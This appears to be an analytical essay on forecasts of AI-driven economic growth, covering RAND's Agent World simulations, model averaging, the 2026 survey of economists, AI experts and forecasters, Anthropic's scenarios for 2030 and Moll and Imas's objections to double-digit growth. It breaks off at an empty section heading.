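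On average, Agent World's economy is 3.6 times as large as Tool World's in 2045. The typical growth lead of 2.6 percentage points a year would make it about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of very fast-growing runs accounts for much of the average. Some runs contain thousands of times as many AI agents as people, and the model has no explicit limit on electricity.

Every run of Agent World assumes that the agents are safe, do what people want, and enter the economy without political resistance or disruption. It also assumes that each agent is at least as productive as a person and that replication becomes possible by 2030. The results are therefore a distribution for growth conditional on these assumptions. Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundaries, not predictions, and gives no probability for either.

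To use the results, a forecaster has to supply the probability of a safe and successful Agent World. If that probability is 40%, and growth would otherwise be near 2%, the probability of average growth above 4.6% is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. This calculation leaves out futures in which agents spread widely and then cause a disaster, and futures in which they do only part of the economy's work.

### Uncertainty within and between models

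More runs would make the RAND results more precise but not more credible. With 1,000 runs, the estimate that Agent World falls behind in 2% of cases has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and 100,000 runs would reduce that error by a factor of ten. But the model does not include the possibility that capable agents arrive in 2040, or that people and agents are poor substitutes, so more runs would not show the effects of either.

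For this reason, a Monte Carlo simulation of one model usually gives too narrow a range. It varies the inputs but treats the equations as certain. Very wide input ranges can instead make the resulting range too wide, and Sytsma's input ranges are wide. Even so, the Agent World range doesn't account for the chance that its assumptions are wrong. Davidson allowed for this kind of error by giving a wider range for the length of the takeoff than his 2023 model did.

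A more systematic method is to average over several models, weighting the probabilities from each by the chance that it is the best guide. For the variance, the square of the standard deviation, this gives

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' means

Suppose one model forecasts growth of 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another forecasts 12% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If both forecasts follow normal curves and the models get equal weight, the combined forecast has a mean of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points, larger than either model's. The probability of growth above 15% is 11%. If the forecaster instead averaged the models' percentiles, as Christensen's survey did with its economists' percentiles, that probability would be 0.1%.

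Actual models differ by at least as much. GATE's default run reaches 23% growth in 2027, while the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations reaches 2.5% in 2075. No plausible change to the savings rate in either model would close that gap. The models differ in how quickly machines take over tasks and how much the remaining tasks limit output.

Forecasters can't simply pool the published results, because GATE models the world, RAND's study models an advanced economy, and both assume that AI succeeds. Models can also share errors. GATE and Agent World both convert computing power into workers, and neither includes government regulation, so averaging their results wouldn't correct that omission. Forecasters also have to assign some probability to cases that none of the models covers.

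The weights are difficult to justify. Statisticians often weight models by how well they fit past data, but models of advanced AI can all reproduce a century of roughly 2% growth and still give different forecasts, so historical growth figures can't determine the right weights. In the two-model example, cutting the faster model's weight from 50% to 20% lowers the probability of growth above 15% from 11% to 4.5%.

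## The 2026 survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

Past growth can't show how much weight each model deserves, so a forecaster may want to know what informed people expect overall. Karger and colleagues ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. All the growth questions are about the United States.

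The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts on the invitation list finished it. Karger and colleagues invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists as a separate group, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the list, so the researchers gave extra weight to senior and North American respondents. The weighting lowered one of the main results, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

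### Three levels of capability

Respondents read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all jobs that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Makes fast but incremental advances in automated laboratories | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
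| Writing | Writes decent short stories | Writes novels that need only normal editing | Writes prize-winning novels |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, at human speed | Do chores and fix plumbing in any home, faster than most people |

They then gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each description most often as the best match. The table shows each group's average probabilities and its median growth forecasts:

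| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–2029, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
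| Growth 2045–2049, slow progress | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Growth 2045–2049, moderate progress | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth for 2045–2049 is similar to recent growth, but it already includes some help from AI. Without that help, an ageing population and lower immigration would slow growth, and the two official forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for those years are only 1.3% and 1.6%.

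The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to allow for regulation, public resistance and slow adoption in their growth forecasts. Readers therefore can't tell from a 3.5% growth forecast under rapid progress whether an economist thinks capable AI would add little to output, or thinks it could add a great deal but governments and businesses would hold it back.

A question about taxing AI gives a little evidence on regulation. The proposed tax was $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy use of electricity for AI, more than a third of the average US electricity price in early 2025. The median economist expected the tax to have no effect on growth in 2025–2029, even under rapid AI progress. Many respondents in every group also thought rapid progress would eventually make new policies more likely, especially income support.

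The 3.3% forecast is less cautious than it looks because it covers years in which AI would not yet have reached the capabilities in the rapid scenario. The first growth period ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date of the scenarios. If US growth averages 2.3% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average about 4% over the next three years for the five-year average to reach 3.3%.

The second period starts 14 years after the scenario date, and the survey did not cover the years in between. One economist wrote that growth would be fastest while businesses were adopting AI, so growth could boom in 2040–2045 and be much lower in 2045–2050. Explosive growth in the 2030s that had ended by 2044 would appear in neither forecast.

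### Two ways to combine forecasters

Karger and colleagues combine the answers in two ways. For their main results, they take the median across respondents separately for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. To study disagreement, they fit a curve to each person's three percentiles and average the curves. This average, called a pooled distribution, applies the mixture rule with forecasters in place of scenarios.

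As with the 2018 survey, pooling usually gives a wider range because it preserves the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster's 80% range is 1% to 3% and another's is 5% to 7%. Averaging them percentile by percentile gives a range of 3% to 5%, where neither forecaster expects growth to be. Pooling gives 1.3% to 6.7%.

The economists' answers show the same effect on a smaller scale. For 2025–2029 under rapid progress, their 80% range is 1.2% to 5.5% by the first method and 1.2% to 6.4% by the second. For 2045–2049, the upper end rises from 7.0% to 8.4%.

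Karger and colleagues think the first method probably gives more accurate forecasts. They cite research showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. If each person's 80% range already contains the truth 80% of the time, adding the disagreement between people makes the combined range too wide. The argument is weaker if the individuals are overconfident, because their ranges are too narrow and the extra width corrects for that.

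Medians are also a poor choice for studying the upper tail, because they don't reflect how extreme a minority's forecasts are. The AI experts' median 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress is 9.3%, but a quarter of them gave 15.9% or more. If that whole quarter had answered 50%, the median would still be 9.3%.

### Growth below 0% and above 10%

The pooled distributions give these rough probabilities for average growth in 2045–2049:

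| | Below 0%, unconditional | Below 0%, rapid progress | Above 10%, unconditional | Above 10%, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.8% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

For 2025–2029, the probability of growth above 10% under rapid progress is 1.5% for economists and about 3.5% for AI experts and superforecasters.

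These figures are less precise than their decimals imply. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each person's three percentiles, and as in the 2018 survey, the tails depend largely on that choice of curve. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its chart in one place. The text gives the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile as 10% in both periods, but if only 3.5% of their distribution for 2025–2029 lies above 10%, the 90th percentile must be below 10% in that period.

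A bigger limitation is that Karger and colleagues capped the pooled growth figures at 10% to keep a few very high forecasts from dominating the measures of spread. They mention that some experts went well above the cap. The published probabilities therefore don't show whether the 10.4% figure for AI experts consists mostly of 11% growth or includes a good deal of 30% growth. Karger and colleagues also didn't ask respondents for the probability of growth above 30%. Their statement that no group forecasts anything like 30% is true of the medians, but we don't know how much probability respondents gave to growth that high.

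The researchers also checked the answers for possible mistakes, such as median growth forecasts above 30% or below −2%, and invited the experts and superforecasters who gave those answers to reconsider. They did not have to change their answers. This review and the removal of some inconsistent answers moved the results only slightly, usually downward. The largest changes in the growth medians were for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, where the superforecasters' median fell from 4.5% to 4.0% and the public's from 5.0% to 4.5%.

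The lower tail, growth below 0%, includes futures as different as a decade of mild decline and the end of humanity. Respondents were instructed to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would have ceased.

### Whether the answers fit together

The mixture rule offers a check on the whole set of forecasts. Weighting the economists' median for each scenario by its probability gives

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% = 2.6%

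for 2045–2049, very close to their unconditional 2.5%. The same calculation gives 2.5% for 2025–2029, which matches exactly. Medians don't have to average out like this, but they should come close if growth in the different scenarios overlaps as much as the economists expect.

The AI experts' scenario forecasts fit their unconditional forecasts less well, averaging 3.7% for 2045–2049 against an unconditional median of 3.0%. A long upper tail could explain part of the gap, because it raises an average more than a median. Some experts may also have lowered their unconditional forecasts toward the historical rate without lowering their scenario forecasts to match.

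The survey's checks would have caught only large contradictions. Karger and colleagues flagged an answer if the weighted average differed from the unconditional forecast by more than five times that forecast. If someone forecast 2.5%, the average had to exceed 15% to be flagged. They discarded answers only if the unconditional median lay outside the range of the person's three scenario medians.

A stricter test is whether each person's unconditional range for growth is wide enough to fit their other answers. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects about 12% growth in that case can't consistently give growth above 5% only a 10% chance. Karger and colleagues had to drop people who failed this test from the variance analysis described below. This removed 7% of the economists for 2025–2029 and 16% for 2045–2049, and about 40% of the public in both periods.

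The unconditional and conditional forecasts are least consistent in the tails. The unconditional chance of growth above 10% must be at least the probability of rapid progress times the chance of such growth in that scenario. For AI experts in 2045–2049, that product is 0.16 × 10.4%, or 1.7%, but their unconditional figure is 1.4%. The superforecasters' unconditional figure for the same period is 0.4%, when it should be at least 0.7%. In 2025–2029, every group's unconditional figure is too low, and three of the four are listed as 0.0%.

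These comparisons are approximate because they multiply group averages. The products could be too high if the people who expect the fastest growth under rapid progress also think rapid progress is least likely, but there is little sign of this among the experts. The normal curves are a more likely cause of the gap. A small chance of very fast growth can lie entirely beyond a person's 90th percentile, and a curve fitted to the other 90% of the forecast will miss it. To estimate the upper tail, it is safer to multiply the scenario probabilities than to use the unconditional distribution.

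### Disagreement about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Most institutions, including the IMF, the OECD and the European Central Bank, estimate less than 1.5 points, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. A 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh produces growth of 18% a year, and the 30-point estimate comes from GATE. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

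The estimates differ as much in their assumptions about AI as in their results. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI could do 20% of tasks and that businesses will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within a decade. AI then affects 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23) and cuts labour costs on them by about a quarter. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do every task within twenty years. Several of the low estimates reuse Acemoglu's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

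Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion from such comparisons that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well it can replace people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* offers a similar explanation, that AI researchers expect AI with general human abilities and most economists don't.

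Karger and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled growth forecasts into four parts. They first separated variance within scenarios from variance between them, much as the last section did with models. Then they split each part into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them:

| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
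| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each respondent's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between respondents. Of the rest, disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about the effects of capable AI.

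A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who assigned an above-median probability to rapid AI progress predicted 2.6% growth for 2025–2029, while the others predicted 2.2%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group's forecast was slightly lower, at 3.3% compared with 3.5%.

But the tiny 0.3% depends heavily on how much growth these economists expect from AI. Under the paper's method,

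variance from disagreement about scenarios = variance of the probabilities of rapid progress × (growth gap)²

where the growth gap is the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the other two scenarios. The published shares for 2025–2029 imply a gap of about one percentage point and a standard deviation of about eight points in the probabilities. A typical disagreement about the pace of AI then changes expected growth by only 0.08 points. If the gap were about seven points and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large.

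The same paper illustrates this with an invented example of two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect a little over 2% otherwise. Disagreement about the pace of AI accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%. The survey result therefore applies to a group that expects even very capable AI to add little to growth. Among people who expect it to add a great deal, the pace of AI could easily be the main source of disagreement. The 10% cap also limits how large the gap can become.

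Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have imagined different systems under the same label, such as AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress or AI far beyond that. Based on the written explanations, they think this was probably a minor problem, since the most common departure from the descriptions was to assume faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots.

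Their analysis also treats slow and moderate progress as one case, although economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 17% to 60%. But growth in the two scenarios is so similar that separating them would probably move only about one of the 16 percentage points.

The problem is more serious for 2045–2049 because the scenarios stop at 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case. Another wrote that the state of AI in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050. The analysis counts disagreement about what AI will be able to do in 2045 as disagreement about growth within a scenario.

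Cunningham compares published estimates based on very different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues compare people who assumed roughly the same AI. Assumptions about AI may well explain most of the gap between 0.07 and 18 points, but the survey shows that they don't explain all of it. In the rapid scenario, AI does research, runs companies and controls skilled robots by 2030, yet the economists still expect 3.5% growth in 2045–2049 and give only a 5% chance to growth above 10%. Davidson gave a 60% chance to explosive growth after advanced AI arrives. His figure is for the whole world and covers any period of explosive growth that starts this century, so the two can't be compared directly, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

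### Reasons for modest growth

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One economist expected AI to spread faster, since most businesses can use it over the internet and need little new equipment. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Early statistics may also be misleading because businesses have to retrain staff and redesign their work before AI pays off, and GDP doesn't count most of that effort as investment.

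Many economists expected trends such as ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Karger and colleagues report that some doubted a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. This is a weak argument against the rapid scenario, because no rich country has had the kind of AI that scenario describes.

A few economists questioned whether people would buy what AI could produce. If most of the income went to the owners of AI companies, spending might grow too slowly to keep up with production. One pointed out that AI could lower the price of services such as medical diagnosis, so their contribution to measured GDP might fall even as people received more of them.

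People leaving the workforce would also slow growth. Under rapid progress, the economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 59.1% in 2030 to 55% in 2050, which alone would reduce annual growth by almost 0.4 percentage points. They expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in 2045–2049, compared with 3.5% for GDP, and the falling share of adults in the workforce could account for most of the difference.

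Respondents who forecast faster growth also tended to forecast lower labor force participation. Among economists who expected at least 5% growth in 2025–2029 under rapid progress, the median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. A simulation that covers both growth and employment should therefore correlate them negatively.

Karger and colleagues suggest that some respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to the historical record because the survey displayed it prominently next to the questions. They also note that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views about AI.

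### Reasons for decline

Respondents described several ways rapid AI progress could reduce output. One economist gave −2% as the 10th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, to allow for the possibility that AI would spread faster than society could adapt. In that scenario, people would lose their incomes, the gains would go to a small group, and consumer spending would collapse. Others mentioned war, political breakdown, and people choosing leisure in a society rich enough not to need their work.

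Some respondents had extinction or a similar catastrophe in mind. A superforecaster put the chance of AI with general human abilities arriving by 2050 above 50%, and the chance of human extinction if it arrives at 40%, which together imply an extinction risk of more than 20%. The superforecaster therefore entered −100% as the 10th percentile. An economist who saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe also entered −100% as the 10th percentile, but gave 20% growth as the best case, a future of "material utopia for all". Neither forecast changes the group medians much, since −100% affects a median no more than any other low number would.

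The economists give growth below zero in 2045–2049 a lower probability under rapid progress (4.4%) than unconditionally (7.2%). By the mixture rule, the probability without rapid progress is about 7.7%. Rapid progress adds new ways for output to fall, but it also raises expected growth, so an ordinary run of bad years is less likely to push the average below zero. The second effect is larger in their forecasts. How reassuring this is depends on whether the remaining risk is of a long recession or a catastrophe, which the survey doesn't distinguish.

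### How the 14% looks now

The 14% estimate may already be out of date. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts who answer monthly questions, completed a shorter version of the survey. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, where a few high answers pulled the average up to 14%. The public's median was almost the same in both surveys, at 20% and 19%. The difference among economists may reflect later news about AI or a different sample.

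The economists in the main survey may not be representative of expert opinion. Karger and colleagues report that in June 2025, before either survey, 361 experts estimated what share of a panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 22% to choose rapid progress. The questions differ somewhat, but this result suggests that some groups of experts already expected faster progress than the economists did.

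Growth forecasts barely changed from the main survey. Under rapid progress, the panel's economists expected growth of 3.0% in 2025–2029, down from 3.3%, and 4.0% in 2045–2049, up from 3.5%.

Anyone revising the 14% forecast for the rapid scenario has to consider robots as well as software. AI that outperformed every programmer but couldn't fix plumbing in an unfamiliar home would match only part of the scenario, and the panel would have to decide at the end of 2030 how much the missing part mattered.

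The next table shows how the forecasts for 2045–2049 would change if rapid progress were more likely. It keeps each group's forecasts within each scenario the same and splits the remaining probability between slow and moderate progress in the same ratio as before. The last two columns include only growth above 10% that follows rapid progress by 2030.

| Probability of rapid progress | Average growth, economists | Average growth, AI experts | Growth above 10%, economists | Growth above 10%, AI experts |
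|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the survey (14% and 16%) | 2.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

By the economists' figures, a ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of rapid AI progress raises the chance of growth above 10% by only half a point. By Davidson's, the same increase in the probability that advanced AI arrives raises the chance of explosive growth by about six points.

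## Scenarios, objections and wagers of 2026

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave growth above 10% only a small chance, even if AI progressed rapidly. In September 2026, two publications examined in detail what would produce or prevent such growth. By then, several people had bet money on the outcome.

### From AI capability to growth

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) models the US economy from 2026 to 2030. Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones also developed the weak-link argument.

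Their model divides jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers. AI can take over tasks in these occupations but not in the rest, which include construction and cooking. AI's effect on productivity is then roughly

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how often people use it for those tasks, and *a* is the gain from each use, measured as a logarithm. The 0.6 is workers' share of national income. In the middle scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

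| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
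| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. The growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 15.4% equals ordinary percentage growth of 16.6%.

GDP rises much more than productivity because of investment. When AI takes over a task from a person, investors build more of the machines that do it. In the extreme scenario, higher productivity adds about 13% to GDP, the larger stock of machines and buildings adds about 24%, and unemployment subtracts about 5%.

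Such rapid investment may be the scenario's least plausible feature. By 2030, the stock of machines and buildings is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Given the model's figures for depreciation and the existing stock, the country would have to invest about three-quarters of its GDP every year from mid-2026, compared with about a quarter without AI. Korinek and colleagues accept that they assume more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that AI needs mostly computing hardware, which companies can build in a year or two with money from all over the world.

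A weaker response from investors would make the projected GDP gain much smaller. The model assumes that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital leads to 3% more capital. With that assumption, and if displaced workers found new jobs at once, its equations would put GDP in the extreme scenario 43% above its path without AI. If the same rise led to only 1% more capital, the gain would be 29%.

The model also leaves out developments that could make growth faster. It has no advanced robots, and AI barely speeds up invention by 2030. Extra research takes decades to pay off in the model, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

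In the extreme scenario, AI therefore raises the level of output substantially but does not permanently raise its growth rate. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, with the same gain per task as in 2030, output would be a little over twice what it would have been without AI. At 15% growth, the economy would reach that level about four years after 2030. Further gains per task would raise that level.

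### What the public expects

The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expected that it would make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% said AI would never make one.

Because the survey didn't ask about economic growth, Korinek and colleagues put the median answer to each question into their model. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive guide to the scenarios, gives the result as GDP 10% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario.

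Respondents disagreed widely despite this apparent moderation. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. The formula gives a productivity gain of 0.2% when every answer is set at its 25th percentile and 22% when every answer is set at its 75th, compared with 14% for the extreme scenario.

### Why three scenarios are not three equal chances

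Korinek and colleagues write of their scenarios, "we attach no probabilities to them". Co-author Peter McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined". Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't say which is more likely. Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist.

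Giving each scenario a one-third chance implies mean growth of 7.7% in the year to January 2030, with a 33% chance of growth around 15%. Weights of 60%, 35% and 5%, with the extreme scenario least likely, imply a mean of 4.1%. Nothing in the paper favours equal weights over these. Equal weights also make each scenario's probability depend on how many scenarios the researchers included. Adding a fourth between the substantial and extreme ones would have cut the chance of the extreme scenario from 33% to 25%, even with no change in the world.

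The extreme scenario also requires *m*, *d* and *a* to take their extreme values together. Suppose each has three equally likely values. If they are independent, the chance of this is 1 in 27, or about 4%. If they always move together, it is 33%. Better AI would probably be used more often, so the true probability should lie somewhere in between, but the scenarios provide no way to determine where.

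To get a probability distribution from the scenarios, a reader has to treat each one as a group of similar futures, since growth of exactly 15.4% is practically impossible. The reader then has to add a probability for each group, a range of growth rates within it, and a probability for everything the scenarios leave out, including recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and capable robots.

The public survey can't supply these weights. Anthropic reports that around 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario, but the share of people who expect an outcome isn't the probability that it will happen. One person in ten could be certain of an outcome that the other nine rule out, whether the evidence for it is good or bad.

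People can easily turn scenarios into forecasts when they repeat them. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported remarks by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The $44 trillion figure matches GDP in the extreme scenario. Clark called the prospect outlandish and said it would require "singularity-like conditions", but the headline leaves out that condition.

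Economists who read a draft for Anthropic disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Moll and Imas: five conditions for double-digit growth

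Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and will continue, and accept that standard growth theory allows any growth rate. Both are economists, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces Imas as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind.

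They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

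This is a useful check on forecasts of sustained growth, but not on forecasts of a single exceptional year, which has little effect on a 15-year average.

Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth.

**Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.** In the extreme scenario, people go from using AI on 10% of the work it can affect to 60% in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and that workers in 23% of firms used generative AI in their own tasks. Most earlier technologies spread much more slowly than AI does in this scenario.

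**People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** If they don't, weak links, such as services that customers want a person to provide, hold growth down. The extreme scenario includes some of this effect. Workers outside cognitive occupations become so scarce that their wages rise 34% above the path without AI, but growth still passes 15%. It is unclear how strong the effect is, and the scenario's elasticity of 0.5 is higher than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

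**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who rely on jobs for income are also the customers. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Owners of capital would therefore have to do almost all the extra spending. Demand need not collapse, because they could buy new data centres instead of consumer goods. But investing three-quarters of GDP would be extraordinary, so this is the strongest of the five objections to 15% growth by 2030.

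**AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy too much economic value.** To bring growth down from 15% to 10%, they would have to cut the year's output by more than 4%, or well over a trillion dollars. Even then, growth could be faster the next year as the economy recovered. A long series of attacks that made companies afraid to use AI would matter more.

**AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.** A short burst of double-digit growth doesn't require this. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster invention and no automation outside cognitive work. Moll and Imas mention the scenario, but it shows that at least one model can produce double-digit growth when their first and last assumptions don't fully hold. Explosive research matters much more for growth that continues after AI has taken over most cognitive work.

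The chance of double-digit growth depends heavily on how many of the five assumptions are necessary. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of double-digit growth would be about 3% if all five were necessary and 12.5% if only three were. Moll and Imas give no such probabilities and say that they aren't making a forecast.

### What the other side replies

Some of the people building AI expect very fast growth. Moll and Imas report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They also quote a post by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advising people to price in "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify how many doublings, and two in a decade would mean growth of about 15% a year.

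In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the Epoch review, responds to the claim that such growth has no precedent. He points to the accelerations that followed farming and the industrial revolution, and adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories, power stations and housing quickly enough to support double-digit growth, but not that a leading economy can grow that fast, because these countries could copy existing technology.

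Another reply is that partial automation may be enough. Potlogea and Ho found with GATE that growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, the same share as in the extreme scenario. But GATE and the model behind that scenario both assume a great deal of investment, so their similar results don't answer the objection about who would pay for it.

Some supporters give explicit odds. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about a 60% chance of extremely rapid growth like that in the scenario *AI 2027*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement mainly to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth.

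### Paying people to agree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether people with a reason to listen to each other would move closer to agreement, as they should if better arguments could settle their dispute. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts forecast, among other things, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100.

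The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. Participants then read each other's arguments, and could earn rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's forecasts. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%.

Participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they might not have thought hard enough about this one. The institute therefore had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

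The Asterisk essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments are weak and that people mostly rely on beliefs formed over a lifetime from evidence that has little to do with AI. Models such as Jones and Tonetti's don't settle the question, because they produce explosive growth under some assumptions and normal growth under others.

Forecasters who start with different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of an outcome by the strength of the evidence. If both groups saw evidence ten times as likely in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that was not, the superforecasters would move from 2.5% to 20% and the AI experts from 25% to 77%.

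This explanation fits the results but doesn't show which starting belief is better. The experiment is also a limited test of the present dispute. It began in 2022, when AI was much less capable and participants had less evidence to judge from, and superforecasters are not economists. The organizers could reward participants for understanding each other, but not for being right about 2100.

### The wager on 2033

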